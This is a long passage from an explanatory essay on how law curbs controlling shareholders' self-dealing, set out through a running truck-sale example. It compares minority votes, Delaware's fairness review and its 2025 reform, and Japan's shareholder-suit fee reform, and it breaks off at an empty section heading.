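The Israeli results, unlike Li's, raise doubt about whether minority votes target excessive pay. Fried and colleagues found that the minority was no more likely to impose a pay cut when an executive was overpaid for the company's size, industry and profits. They suggest that shareholders relied on other indicators of excessive pay. Funds may instead have demanded concessions from everybody, whether or not the pay was too high.

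Most small shareholders have too little at stake to study a deal. Jain, He and Sunder make the related point in *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting* that a right to vote assumes voters who can process the information and decide. But the vote can work without every shareholder being informed. In the Buyer example, the holders of slightly more than 12% of the shares decide, and a few large funds might own that much. They don't need to know exactly what the trucks are worth, and it may be enough for them to ask why James refused to let other dealers bid.

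Large funds often hire proxy advisers, firms that read the proposals put to shareholders and recommend how to vote. Two of them, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Critics object that an adviser can cause a deal to be voted down by applying a standard checklist, though it has no money at stake and too little time for each of the thousands of meetings it covers. ISS has also sold governance advice to companies whose proposals it rates. But without an adviser, a fund with shares in several thousand companies would usually vote with no research, and clients are free to ignore the advice. The advisers' power may be waning, since Glass Lewis announced in 2025 that it would stop issuing a standard house recommendation by 2027.

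Another worry is that minority shareholders will use their veto to extort concessions. Suppose Seller's idle trucks are worth $80 to Seller and $120 to Buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $40 of value. At $115, James gains $34.50 through his two stakes and Buyer's minority gains $2. At $85, he gains $25.50 and the minority gains $14. If the minority rejects $115 and accepts $85, James gains $9 less, but the sale still creates $40 of value. He gains either way, so tough bargaining alone should not prevent the sale.

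Value is lost when the bargaining breaks down. In this example, one fund with 12% of Buyer's shares could block the sale alone. It might do so to gain a reputation for toughness, or to hold out for a private favor such as a buyback of its shares at a high price. The fund has a reason not to block a sale at $85, because it would give up its own gain of $4.20. The law can also deny a vote to anyone who has taken a side payment. But neither the Israeli nor the Indian study can count the good deals that nobody proposed, so the losses from hold-up remain largely unmeasured.

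The greater danger is probably that the minority will be too friendly to insiders. An asset manager may belong to a bank that lends to the controlling family or wants to manage its employees' pensions. Assaf Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh studied Israeli votes from before the reform and found that institutions rarely opposed insiders' proposals, though those without other business interests did so more often. An index fund can have a subtler conflict. If it owns 2% of both Buyer and Seller, it has no financial reason to care about the price, yet the usual rules would count it as a disinterested voter.

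Controllers can also place shares with allies. If a friendly company holds 5% of Buyer and the law treats it as part of the minority, it supplies 5 of the 12 percentage points that James needs. He then needs only 37% of the other votes cast.

A 2015 merger of two Samsung companies illustrates both problems, although the founding family was allowed to vote. Critics said the terms favored the family, and the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis recommended voting against the merger. Before the meeting, Samsung C&T, one of the merging companies, sold its treasury shares to KCC, a friendly company, which voted them in favor. The National Pension Service, which owned about 11% of Samsung C&T, also voted in favor. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed with 69.5%. Korean courts later convicted a former health minister of pressuring the pension fund. A rule that excluded only the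 Samsung family would probably have counted both the fund and KCC as minority shareholders.

The law can reduce these problems by defining the controller's allies broadly, making funds publish their votes and excluding investors with business ties to the controller. Each step makes it harder to determine who may vote, and both controllers and objectors can exploit uncertainty about the count. The veto is valuable to large investors when they do oppose controllers. According to a study by Yu-Hsin Lin, cited by Fried and colleagues, activist shareholders in Hong Kong use the veto more than any other tool, and it is the most effective one.

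### Britain, the European Union and India today

Britain was the model for many of these rules, but it abandoned the shareholder vote in July 2024 because the Financial Conduct Authority wanted to make London more attractive to companies choosing where to list. If a related-party transaction reaches 5% on the regulator's size tests, the company's board must now approve it without the conflicted directors. The company's sponsor, an approved adviser that is usually an investment bank, must also confirm that the terms are fair and reasonable for shareholders. An outside adviser would still review James's purchase, but Buyer's minority shareholders could no longer block it. Losing the vote would by itself lower Britain's score on the anti-self-dealing index by 0.25.

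Investors who dislike a deal can still vote against the directors who approved it, but that does not reverse the deal. The British change could provide evidence, because the same companies operated under both systems within a few years.

Article 9c of the European Union's Shareholder Rights Directive requires either the shareholders' meeting or the board to approve material related-party transactions, under procedures that keep the related party from exploiting its position. The EU has never required a vote by minority shareholders. The related party may not take part in the decision, but a member state can let a controlling shareholder vote if its law prevents that shareholder from passing the deal over the opposition of most unrelated shareholders or most independent directors. States can also exempt ordinary business transactions on normal market terms.

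In Germany, a deal worth more than 1.5% of the company's assets needs the approval of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. In Italy, large deals need the approval of a committee of independent directors. If the committee refuses, the company can ask its shareholders instead, provided its own procedures allow this, and shareholders with no ties to the insider can then block the deal. This spares shareholders from voting on deals the committee approves, but they must rely on the committee to reject the harmful ones.

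India has kept the vote and raised the size at which it applies. Since 2022 a related-party transaction had needed approval if it exceeded 10 billion rupees or 10% of the company's consolidated annual turnover, whichever was lower. Large companies complained that the fixed limit made them hold votes on routine trade within their groups. In late 2025 SEBI replaced it with a sliding scale:

| Annual turnover, billion rupees | A deal needs a vote above |
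|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 10% of turnover |
| 200 to 400 | 20 billion, plus 5% of turnover above 200 billion |
| Over 400 | 30 billion, plus 2.5% of turnover above 400 billion, up to a maximum of 50 billion |

The limit above which a deal with the controller needs the other shareholders' approval stays the same for companies with a turnover below 100 billion rupees. For a company with a turnover of a trillion rupees, the limit rises from 10 billion to 45 billion rupees. Deals below the limit still go to the audit committee, where only the independent directors may approve them.

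## Court review of fairness and how it compares with advance approval

When no independent party has approved a conflicted deal, minority shareholders can still ask a judge to review it afterwards. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court will not ask whether a contract was wise if the directors behind it were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake. A controller who stands on both sides of the contract does not get that deference, and the court applies the entire fairness test instead. Delaware's test covers most large American companies, since 68% of the S&P 500 is incorporated there, according to *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21* (Pacces, 2026).

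### Fair dealing and fair price

Under entire fairness, the defendants start with the burden of proof, whereas in most lawsuits it falls on the plaintiff. James would have to satisfy the judge that both the bargaining over the trucks and the price were fair.

The modern test for controllers comes from the 1983 decision reproduced in Open Casebook's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*. Signal, which controlled UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who worked for Signal had used UOP's figures to calculate that $24 would still be a good price for Signal, but they never showed their analysis to UOP's outside directors or the minority shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not fair dealing, which covers who proposed a deal and when, who bargained for the company, and what the people voting on it knew. The court added that the result might have been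 different if a committee of independent directors had negotiated for UOP.

A fair price is roughly what the company would have paid a stranger. Each side hires an expert, the experts disagree, and the judge has to choose between them or work out another figure. Korsmo and Myers (2026) explain that courts accept any price within a "range of fairness" because they worried that too strict a test would block useful deals. If honest appraisers would value the trucks at anything from $9 million to $11 million, James can charge $11 million. Compared with a price at the midpoint, the minority shareholders lose $400,000, which they cannot recover in court.

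At trial, the burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced. It matters more before trial, because a suit is hard to dismiss when the plaintiff does not have to prove unfairness. Once the suit goes ahead, the plaintiff can demand the insider's emails, and many defendants would rather settle.

A judge who finds a deal unfair can block it before it closes, cancel it afterwards, or let it stand and make the controller pay. In 2005 Grupo México sold a Mexican mining business to Southern Peru Copper, a company it controlled, for Southern Peru shares worth about $3.1 billion. A committee of independent directors had negotiated the deal with help from its own advisers. The judge, Leo Strine, found that the committee had tried to justify Grupo México's price instead of testing it. In 2011 he let the deal stand but ordered Grupo México to pay about $2 billion, including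 interest. But the money went to Southern Peru, and Grupo México by then owned about 80% of that company.

### What it would take to deter James

James has the same advantage on a smaller scale. If Buyer overpays by $100 and nobody challenges the deal, James is $30 better off. Suppose courts catch one unfair deal in four and do no more than reverse it. James then keeps $30 three times out of four and otherwise ends up where he started, so he makes an average of $22.50 per attempt. Reversal alone can never make him expect a loss, because he would break even even if courts caught every deal.

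To deter James, the court must penalize him personally as well as reverse the deal. If *p* is the chance that he is caught and *F* is the penalty, he can expect to lose money on the deal when *pF* exceeds (1 − *p*) × $30. If the chance is one in four, *F* must exceed $90, which is three times his gain. It must exceed $30 if the chance is one in two and $270 if it is one in ten.

| What happens if the court catches James | His result when caught | What he expects at one chance in four |
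|---|---|---|
| The deal is void | 0 | +$22.50 |
| He pays Buyer $100 | −$10 | +$20 |
| He pays Buyer $300 | −$90 | 0 |
| The deal is void and he pays a $90 penalty | −$90 | 0 |

James gets back 60% of any damages through his shares in Buyer, so damages must be three times the overpayment to match a $90 penalty. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears these cases, traditionally does not award punitive damages, so it has trouble reaching that level. The calculation leaves out legal fees and the embarrassment of a long published opinion, which would presumably also deter James.

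Heavier penalties also make judicial mistakes more harmful. If the court wrongly condemned one fair deal in twenty, and James had to give up his profit and pay $90 each time it did, he would avoid fair deals that earned him less than about $5, including some that would have helped Buyer.

### A veto or a court-set price

The choice between a shareholder vote and a fairness suit therefore depends partly on the kind of mistake each produces. Goshen (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Publicly-Traded and Closely-Held Corporations*, restates an argument he first made in 2003, using two terms from the law of property. A property rule lets an owner refuse to sell at any price. A liability rule lets someone take the asset without consent if he pays what a court decides it is worth. Majority-of-the-minority approval protects minority shareholders with a property rule, while entire fairness protects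 them only with a liability rule, because the controller can force the deal through and argue about the price later.

The veto's effect depends on how courts treat violations. If James votes when he should have abstained, and the court checks whether the price was fair instead of cancelling the deal, the veto becomes a liability rule. Goshen cites Italy as a country where this happened.

In Goshen's example, the minority values an asset at $100 and the majority values it at $200. A sale at any price in between creates $100 of value. Under the fairness test, the majority can offer $101, and a court will accept it because a willing buyer and a willing seller could have agreed on that price. A veto lets the minority hold out for a price closer to $199. But the minority does not know how much the majority values the asset. If it turns down $180 and demands $201, the sale collapses, and the minority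 keeps an asset it values at $100 instead of receiving $180.

Courts can make the opposite mistake. A judge might misjudge the value and approve a price of $95. Goshen calls this deal inefficient, which seems slightly off, because the asset still goes to the owner who values it more, even though the minority loses $5. Total wealth falls only if the majority values the asset less than the minority does, say at $97, and takes it for $95. Both mistakes make people less willing to buy minority shares in the future.

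Whether a vote or court review does less damage depends on how many of the proposed deals are good. Suppose a vote stops every bad deal but also 5% of the good ones, while a court stops 70% of the bad deals and none of the good ones. If 90 out of 100 deals are good, the vote blocks 4.5 good deals and the court lets through 3 bad ones. If only 10 are good, the vote blocks 0.5 good deals and the court lets through 27 bad ones. The rule also affects the mix of deals, since controllers propose fewer bad ones when they expect to lose the vote.

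Advance approval requires more decisions than court review, because shareholders have to vote on every deal above the size limit, whereas a court hears only the deals that somebody challenges. But a judge reviewing a vote has the fairly simple job of checking that shareholders had the facts and that the voters were disinterested, while a judge setting a price has to assess forecasts of interest rates and cash flows. Goshen concludes that the veto needs capable investors and minimally honest courts, while the fairness test needs expert courts.

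He thinks this explains why countries chose as they did:

- Delaware had fast, specialized judges and could afford the fairness test.
- In Britain most judges had no particular business expertise, but institutions held 70% of the shares in listed companies, and the stock exchange imposed a vote.
- Canadian courts were less practiced at valuation and takeovers were rare, so Ontario's securities regulator required a majority of the minority for certain large deals, and two-thirds if the price fell outside an independent valuation.
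- Israel combined a vote, which then needed the support of only a third of the minority, with a fairness requirement.

All four jurisdictions used a fairness test for private companies. In a company with three shareholders, a veto would let either of the other two block any deal with the third, and a shareholder who wanted to leave would have no market in which to sell their shares.

Goshen inferred these costs from general descriptions of each country's courts and investors rather than measuring them, so the good fit is only modest support for his theory. Later events fit the theory less well. Israel strengthened its vote requirement, and minority shareholders there used it to hold down controllers' pay, but Britain dropped its requirement in 2024 to attract listings. The theory compares only negotiation and court costs, so it leaves out competition between jurisdictions for companies, which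 has driven the biggest recent changes, including Delaware's.

Other scholars doubt that judges, even good ones, should set prices. Pacces points out that equipment or services tailored to one company may have no market price to compare against, and that a judge who knows how a deal turned out will find it hard to assess it as it looked at the time. He would have courts review only the approval process. Goshen, Hamdani and Lund (2025), in *Fixing MFW*, would also have courts avoid valuation when the interested parties have endorsed both the deal and its price. Licht, in *Farewell to Fairness*, wants Delaware to move toward retiring the fairness test. Gutierrez and Saez compare the existing regimes in a formal model and argue that a long-term contract using options could be more efficient than any of them at limiting what a controller takes.

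### How approvals softened the test

For decades, Delaware's courts had been giving more weight to how deals were approved. They first limited which deals they reviewed for fairness. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), minority shareholders complained that a parent company had made its subsidiary pay large dividends because the parent needed cash. The Delaware Supreme Court saw no self-dealing, because every shareholder received the same amount per share. But it applied the fairness test to the subsidiary's failure to enforce a contract with another of the parent's companies, because only the parent gained from the breach.

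For ordinary directors and officers, approval by informed, disinterested directors or shareholders was enough to end a court's review of fairness, according to Open Casebook. When the insider was a controlling shareholder, *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) held that approval by an independent committee or by the minority shareholders only shifted the burden of proof, so that the plaintiff had to prove the deal unfair. The court reasoned that a controller exerts "inherent coercion" over directors and minority shareholders even without making threats. Obtaining both approvals gave a controller no more protection than obtaining one, so few had any reason to risk a shareholder vote.

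The court changed the incentive in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called MFW. A controller could now get the business judgment rule by agreeing from the outset to proceed only with the approval of both the committee and the minority shareholders. The committee had to be independent, act with care, and be free to choose its advisers and reject the deal definitively. The minority's vote had to be informed and uncoerced. If any of these conditions failed, the court would apply entire fairness.

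Plaintiffs' lawyers looked for the easiest condition to attack. If they could show that a committee member had ties to the controller, they could also argue that shareholders had voted without knowing about those ties, which would undermine both approvals. Pacces notes that the controller could then fail to get even the shift in the burden of proof.

Both *Lynch* and MFW were about buyouts of the minority, and it was disputed how far MFW reached beyond them. The Match decision of 2024, which concerned the separation of the online dating company Match from its controller IAC, settled the question. The court held that any deal in which a controller receives something the other shareholders do not needs both approvals to escape the fairness test, and that every member of the committee has to be independent. For James's trucks, the position would have been:

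| What James obtained | After *Lynch* | After Match | After the 2025 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither approval | Defendants prove fairness | Defendants prove fairness | Defendants prove fairness |
| A committee or a minority vote | Plaintiff proves unfairness | Plaintiff proves unfairness | Protected |
| Both | Plaintiff proves unfairness | Protected | Protected |

The lawsuit over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla did more than Match to turn executives against Delaware. In 2018 Tesla granted Musk share options worth up to about $56 billion if the company hit ambitious targets, and its other shareholders voted in favor. Musk had about 22% of the votes, but in January 2024 the Court of Chancery found that he controlled this particular transaction. It also found that shareholders were not properly informed about the directors' ties to him and that Tesla had failed to prove the pay fair. The court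 cancelled the whole package. Shareholders approved it again that June, but in December the court declined to reverse its decision.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay and awarded damages of $1. Pacces reads the decision as confirming that Musk had breached his duty. *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Two* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) describes it as a narrow ruling on the remedy that avoided deciding when a minority shareholder counts as a controller or what a later vote can cure. Cancelling a contract is supposed to return both sides to their starting positions, which is difficult once one of them has done years of work under it.

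### Delaware's reform of 2025

By then Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas, Musk was urging other companies to leave, and several controllers had announced that they might. Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Chekroun and colleagues report that lawyers from firms representing Meta, Musk and Tesla had attended meetings in Delaware that February. The legislature passed the bill within weeks, bypassing the state's usual slow process for amending company law.

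Under the new rules, approval by either a committee of directors or a vote of the minority stockholders is enough, unless the controller is taking the company private, which still requires both. The committee must have at least two disinterested directors who act in good faith and without gross negligence, and the minority's vote must be informed and uncoerced. Most controllers will choose the committee, which is cheaper and less likely to refuse. A director who meets the stock exchange's independence criteria counts as disinterested unless the plaintiff has "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary, and nomination by the controller is not enough.

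If the two directors James chose for Buyer's board met those criteria, he could put them on the committee, have them approve the trucks, and keep a court from considering the price. A shareholder who objected would have to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, were badly informed or had a material interest in the deal. SB 21 made this harder by also narrowing shareholders' right to inspect company records. According to Chekroun and colleagues, shareholders can no longer inspect directors' and officers' communications, where evidence of pressure from James would most likely be.

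The anti-self-dealing index would probably not capture any of this. In its hypothetical case, James obtains only the approvals the law requires, and SB 21 offers legal protection for getting an approval but does not require one.

The bill also redefined control. Under the old case-by-case test, a court could find that someone with a modest stake had dominated the company. Now an investor with less than a third of the votes is not a controller under the statute unless he has a contractual right to choose most of the board (Bishop, Grace and Nili, *Influence Without Control*, 2026). Musk, with 22%, would have fallen outside this definition. The law also limits controllers' liability for mere carelessness and applies to most past deals as well as future ones (Mayer Brown, 2026).

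A shareholder of Clearway Energy soon challenged that last provision. He claimed that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an interest in an Idaho wind project, and he argued that the legislature could not take fairness cases away from the Court of Chancery or wipe out existing claims. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026) describes the decision as unanimous.

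The judges reasoned that the Court of Chancery would still hear these cases, and that the statute had changed only how that court reviewed them and what relief it could give once a deal had the required approval. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, report that the Supreme Court thought it "highly questionable" that the shareholder had lost any property in claims that already existed, because he could still sue and nobody has a vested right to the law staying as it is.

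Supporters of SB 21 have a serious argument that does not depend on Musk. *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions* (Bainbridge 2024) called for looser review months before the bill. On this view, judges had become automatically suspicious of controllers, and almost any deal with one led to a lawsuit and an expensive settlement. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani) adds that founders often keep control to pursue an idea that investors do not yet believe in. If the idea works, everyone's shares rise, so a rule that makes control too risky could also cost minority shareholders money.

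The benefits of the clearer definition of control are less controversial. Bishop and colleagues interviewed ten leading corporate lawyers, who described growing worry among funds with minority stakes. The paper gives the example of Pershing Square, a hedge fund that used a 14.2% stake in Canadian Pacific Railway to force out the railway's chief executive in 2012. Under Delaware's old test, an investor like that could not rule out a judge later calling it a controller.

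Pacces takes a middle position. He accepts that directors who depend on the controller for their seats may let bad deals through, but he thinks the statute's open-ended terms, such as "good faith" and "uncoerced", allow judges to deal with sham approvals. Companies can also write stricter rules into their charters. Both protections are available in principle, but the first works only if a shareholder finds out that an approval was a sham, and the second only if a controller volunteers to bind himself. A controller is most likely to do so when he is about to sell shares to the public and least likely afterwards, when the minority needs the protection.

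### What investors made of it

Two event studies tested whether SB 21 cost shareholders money and reached different conclusions. Khoo and Tallarita's *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* examined share prices around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* followed prices for more than five weeks, until the governor had signed the bill.

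| | Khoo and Tallarita | Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 largest in Delaware, 1,000 largest elsewhere | S&P 500 |
| Dates | Window around 18 February | 17 February to 26 March, plus key dates |
| Adjusted for | Size, profitability, debt and other traits | Overall market return |
| Delaware companies | Fell 1.4% relative to the others | No detectable difference |
| Companies with dual-class shares | Fell a further 2.3% | No detectable difference |

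Khoo and Tallarita estimate the total loss at about $700 billion. The loss was larger where insiders had more power. Each additional 10 percentage points of votes held by the largest holder was associated with a further loss of 0.25%, so a company whose largest holder had half the votes lost about one percentage point more than one whose largest holder had a tenth.

The study that found no effect could easily have missed one of this size. If 68% of the S&P 500 is incorporated in Delaware, the study compared about 340 companies with about 160. Over five weeks, the returns of large companies might typically be about 10 points above or below the average. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would then be almost two points either way, and a loss of 1.4% would fall within it. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff call their analysis simple and say that it lacks the controls such a study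 would normally need. They also suggest that the very largest companies may be the least prone to abuse, and that prices would not move much if investors expected companies to switch states easily.

Khoo and Tallarita have the better design, but a 1.4% drop is surprisingly large. Dyck and Zingales had estimated that control of an American company was worth only about 1% of its shares, and many large Delaware companies do not have a controller. If self-dealing explained the whole drop, investors must have expected insiders to take more than twice as much as before. Some of the loss may come from the limits on inspecting records, which weaken shareholder lawsuits of every kind. Pacces suggests another part was uncertainty about how courts would apply the bill. He cites an appendix to a later version of the study, from December 2025, which shows that some of the losses reversed after the state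 bar's amendments clarified the courts' role. The pattern across companies is stronger evidence of expected self-dealing than the average drop, since general uncertainty about Delaware law should not have hurt companies with powerful insiders the most.

Khoo and Tallarita also found that the share prices of affected companies reacted little or not at all to Match, decided a few months earlier. This is evidence against the view of SB 21's supporters that the decision burdened business, but it is weaker than it looks. The court said it was confirming existing law, and prices do not respond to what traders already expect.

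Incorporation figures also favor the reform. New incorporations in Delaware rose substantially in 2025, and by more than the American average, according to a January 2026 count that Pacces cites. He reasons that companies hoping to raise money would have avoided Delaware if investors now trusted it less. But founders choose where to incorporate, and they may like the new rules for the same reasons that minority shareholders dislike them. Most new companies never sell shares to the public, and Pacces acknowledges that those that do may have no more protective state to choose.

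## Shareholder lawsuits and Japan's 1993 filing-fee reform

Even the strictest fairness test protects shareholders only if someone sues. When Buyer overpays James for trucks, a minority shareholder usually has to bring a derivative suit. That shareholder does the work and takes the risk, but any money recovered goes to Buyer.

### Who gains from a derivative suit

Suppose Buyer paid $10 million for trucks worth $7 million. A shareholder with 1% of Buyer has an even chance of winning the $3 million back for the company, and the case will cost her $200,000 whatever the result. On average Buyer would recover $1.5 million, and her share of that would be $15,000, so she can expect to lose $185,000 by suing. The minority shareholders together own 40% of Buyer and would gain $600,000 on average, three times the cost of the case, but she can't make the others contribute.

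If *s* is her fraction of the shares, *p* the chance of winning, *D* the amount at stake and *C* the cost, suing pays only when *s* × *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. In this example she would need more than 13% of Buyer. Procedural rules can raise or lower that figure a great deal:

| Rule or circumstance | Smallest stake at which suing pays |
|---|---|
| She pays her own costs, win or lose | 13.3% |
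| The same, but she can't get Buyer's documents and her chance falls to one in ten | 66.7% |
| Buyer repays her costs if she wins | 7.1% |
| The loser pays both sides' costs, $200,000 each | 13.3% |
| The same, but her chance is four in five | 3.3% |
| A lawyer bears the costs in return for part of the recovery | Any |

Access to evidence matters most in this example. If the chance of winning is one in ten, even all the minority shareholders acting together would do better to drop the case. A loser-pays rule helps plaintiffs with strong cases and hurts those with doubtful ones, and it discourages anyone who can't afford to lose $400,000.

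Filing fees and bonds add costs at the start, when the plaintiff knows least about her chances. A bond is money she deposits in case she ends up owing the defendants something. A minimum shareholding rule excludes small investors, many of whom might have sued with a lawyer paying the costs. The shareholders who can still sue have little reason to, since one with 3% of Buyer would gain only $45,000 on average from a suit that costs $200,000.

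American law deals with the problem mainly by paying the plaintiff's lawyer a share of the recovery. If the lawyer in the example bears the costs and takes 25% of any recovery, the average fee is $375,000, leaving an average profit of $175,000 after costs. In the Southern Peru case, the plaintiff's lawyers received about $304 million, or 15% of the award.

But the lawyer then decides which cases go ahead and how they end. If the overpayment had been $1.2 million, the average fee would have been $150,000 and the lawyer would have refused the case, although the minority as a group stood to gain $240,000. If James's side offers an early settlement in which Buyer adopts a new conflicts policy and pays $300,000 in legal fees, the lawyer does better by accepting than by going to trial. The minority gets the new policy but bears 40% of the fee.

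### Japan's filing fee

Japan adopted the derivative suit from the United States in 1950, during the American occupation. Any shareholder who had held shares for six months could sue, but according to Fujita (2006), in *Transformation of the Management Liability Regime in Japan*, shareholders brought about twenty suits between 1950 and 1990. Nakahigashi and Puchniak (2012), in *Land of the rising derivative action*, report that no Japanese suit brought before the mid-1980s succeeded, and that almost a fifth of American listed companies faced at least one derivative suit in the same period.

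Scholars at first attributed the rarity of shareholder suits in Japan to a cultural dislike of open conflict. From the late 1980s, most of them blamed cost instead. Japanese plaintiffs pay a fee when they file, and the fee rises with the amount claimed. In shareholder suits, courts based the fee on everything the directors allegedly owed the company, even though the plaintiff would receive only a small fraction of it. The loser ultimately bore the fee, but the plaintiff had to pay it up front.

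The rule was tested when shareholders sued the directors of Nikko Securities, one of the brokers that had secretly compensated favored clients for trading losses. The shareholders sought about ¥47 billion, which at the usual rate meant a filing fee of about ¥235 million, or some $2 million. In 1993 the Tokyo High Court set the fee at ¥8,200, reasoning that a derivative suit is not a claim to property because the plaintiff asks for nothing for herself. Fujita, who lists the case under the parties' names as *Asai v. Iwasaki*, reports that the Supreme Court later refused to hear an appeal.

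Parliament put the same rule into the Commercial Code that year. The code now treated every derivative suit as a claim for ¥950,000, which fixed the fee at ¥8,200 (about $75) regardless of how much the plaintiff sought. Business groups hardly objected. Motoyoshi Nishikawa, who represented industry in the reform talks, later recalled that companies regretted having agreed so easily without getting safeguards in exchange.

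Fujita gives the number of derivative suits pending in district courts at the end of each year:

| Year | Suits pending | Year | Suits pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76 | 2000 | 187 |
| 1994 | 129 | 2001 | 166 |
| 1995 | 148 | 2002 | 141 |
| 1996 | 150 | 2003 | 150 |
| 1997 | 172 | 2004 | 126 |
| 1998 | 186 | 2005 | 102 |
| 1999 | 202 | | |

These figures count unfinished cases, so a suit that lasted four years appears four times, and some of the growth up to 1999 may be a backlog. The series shows that suits became common, but because it starts after the fee had fallen, we can't tell from it whether they had begun to increase before the reform.

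### Why Japanese shareholders sue

A low filing fee removes only one of the costs of suing, and a shareholder with a tiny stake still gains almost nothing by winning. The simplest explanation for the boom in Japanese shareholder lawsuits, that shareholders had always wanted to sue and the fee had stopped them, doesn't account for this small gain. The two main accounts of the boom differ on this point.

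West (2001), in *Why Shareholders Sue*, found that most plaintiffs lost, few cases settled, settlements were small and the suits did not directly raise the companies' share prices. He concluded that lawyers' incentives explained most of the suits, as they do in the United States. To explain the rest, he pointed to non-monetary motives, insurance, corporate troublemakers and "piggybacking" on enforcement actions begun by others.

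Nakahigashi and Puchniak reject both the lower fee and the lawyers as the main explanation for the rise in derivative suits. In what they describe as the largest empirical study of the subject, they found that the rise began several years before 1993 and that neither shareholders nor lawyers made money from the suits afterwards. They also point out that, even with the low fee, Japan's rules resemble those of countries where hardly anyone brings a derivative suit. Japan has weak rights to evidence before trial, modest damages and no American-style contingency fees.

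They divide the plaintiffs into two groups. Some have a non-financial purpose, above all the Kabunushi Ombudsman, an activist shareholders' group that sues to advance a political agenda. Others are mistaken, because they overrate their chances or copy other people who have sued.

Both accounts agree that the plaintiffs don't gain financially, and they differ mostly about the lawyers. Nakahigashi and Puchniak's timing evidence is a serious problem for the view that the reform caused the whole increase. It doesn't show that the fee was unimportant, though, since neither an activist group nor an ordinary investor could pay ¥235 million. The fee may have kept suits rare until the scandals of the early 1990s gave people a reason to bring them. The claim that some plaintiffs sued by mistake is harder to assess. Almost any suit that loses money and has no political aim could be classed as a mistake,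 so showing that error explains these suits would require evidence of what the plaintiffs believed when they filed.

Activists choose defendants for their own reasons and may not be interested in a controlling shareholder who quietly overcharges the company. Japanese derivative suits are also brought mainly against directors, so a controlling shareholder who stays off the board is largely protected from them. The best-known cases have been about lawbreaking and poor oversight.

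### What share prices show

To test whether the suits benefited shareholders, researchers looked at share prices. Studies by West and by Fukuda, which Fujita reviews, found that a company's shares barely moved, and perhaps fell slightly, when someone sued its directors. American studies had found much the same. One would expect this when plaintiffs usually lose and recover little when they win.

It is also a poor test of deterrence. A suit against one company's directors may make directors at many other companies more careful, but those companies' share prices don't move on the day of the filing. Fujita adds that the threat of a suit may be worth having even if the suit itself costs more than it brings in. If a company sues only when the suit pays for itself, its directors have little reason to fear being sued over small abuses.

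Hirose and Yanagawa studied how the shares of the 225 companies in the Nikkei index reacted to the 1993 reform, before most of the suits were filed. Shares in companies whose directors were sued soon afterwards did worse than the others, and fell further where the directors went on to lose. Those suits mostly concerned conduct before 1993, which the reform couldn't have changed. Hirose and Yanagawa infer that investors already had some idea which directors had misbehaved, and expected the reform to bring suits against them. They conclude that the reform strengthened the monitoring of managers.

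That argument is ingenious, but it takes several steps to get from the prices to the conclusion. Investors who could pick out future defendants may have expected legal bills and bad publicity for those companies. Fujita notes that the argument also assumes the courts found against the right people, and that the benefits of closer monitoring could still be smaller than the cost of pointless suits. The study supports the claim that suits were brought against companies with something to hide. It does not show whether directors of other companies behaved better, which is hard to judge from company profits because of Japan's long recession.

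### How Japan reined in the suits

Courts responded first, by making plaintiffs post bonds. The Commercial Code let a judge require a bond if the defendant made a plausible case that the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. Defendants almost always asked for one, and judges often agreed. Most orders rested on a finding that the plaintiff would very probably lose and knew it, and a few on a finding that the plaintiff sought improper gain.

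Formally, a bond secures the directors' claim against someone who has sued them wrongfully. Fujita thinks that when judges decided whether to order one, they were really considering whether the suit served shareholders as a group, as American courts do openly. Share prices rose when a court ordered a bond, so investors seem to have welcomed the end of many of these suits. But a bond can't stop a suit that the plaintiff might well win but that would cost the company more than it would recover. In 2005 the government proposed letting judges dismiss such cases, but parliament removed the provision to avoid weakening the check on managers.

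Companies also won the right to join a suit on the directors' side. The Supreme Court allowed this in some cases in 2001, and since the company law of 2005 any company can do it if it follows the required procedure, including getting its statutory auditors' consent. In a suit over James's trucks, Buyer could pay lawyers to argue that it had not been cheated.

A single case led to the liability caps. In 1995 Daiwa Bank revealed that a trader in New York had lost $1.1 billion in unauthorized trades, and that the bank had delayed telling the American authorities. In 2000 the Osaka District Court ordered eleven current and former directors to pay $775 million. Aronson (2003), in *Reconsidering the Importance of Law in Japanese Corporate Governance*, describes a rush for directors' liability insurance, a breakdown in the market for it, and new legislation. The directors eventually settled for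 ¥250 million, about 0.3% of the award.

The 2001 law let companies cap directors' liability for carelessness at six years' pay for those who represent the company, four for other inside directors and two for outside directors. The cap requires a supermajority vote of shareholders, or a board decision or contract that the company's charter allows. Before 2001, releasing a director from liability required the unanimous consent of shareholders, which was practically impossible to get in a listed company. By 2004, about 15% of listed companies had changed their charters to let the board reduce liability.

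The 2001 caps on directors' liability excluded self-dealing and gross negligence. At the time, a director who damaged the company by trading with it was liable even if the board had approved the deal and he had not been careless. Colleagues who had allowed the deal without objecting were liable too. The 2005 law extended the caps to those colleagues but not to a director who had dealt with the company for his own benefit. James would therefore still owe the full amount, while the directors who did not object to the truck deal might owe only a few years' pay.

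Fujita reports a suggestion that the caps might make judges more willing to find directors liable. Japanese judges have little discretion over damages, so before 2001 a finding of liability could bankrupt a director, and a judge might hesitate to do that over an ordinary lapse. Nobody had tested the idea when he wrote.

### The Tokyo Electric directors

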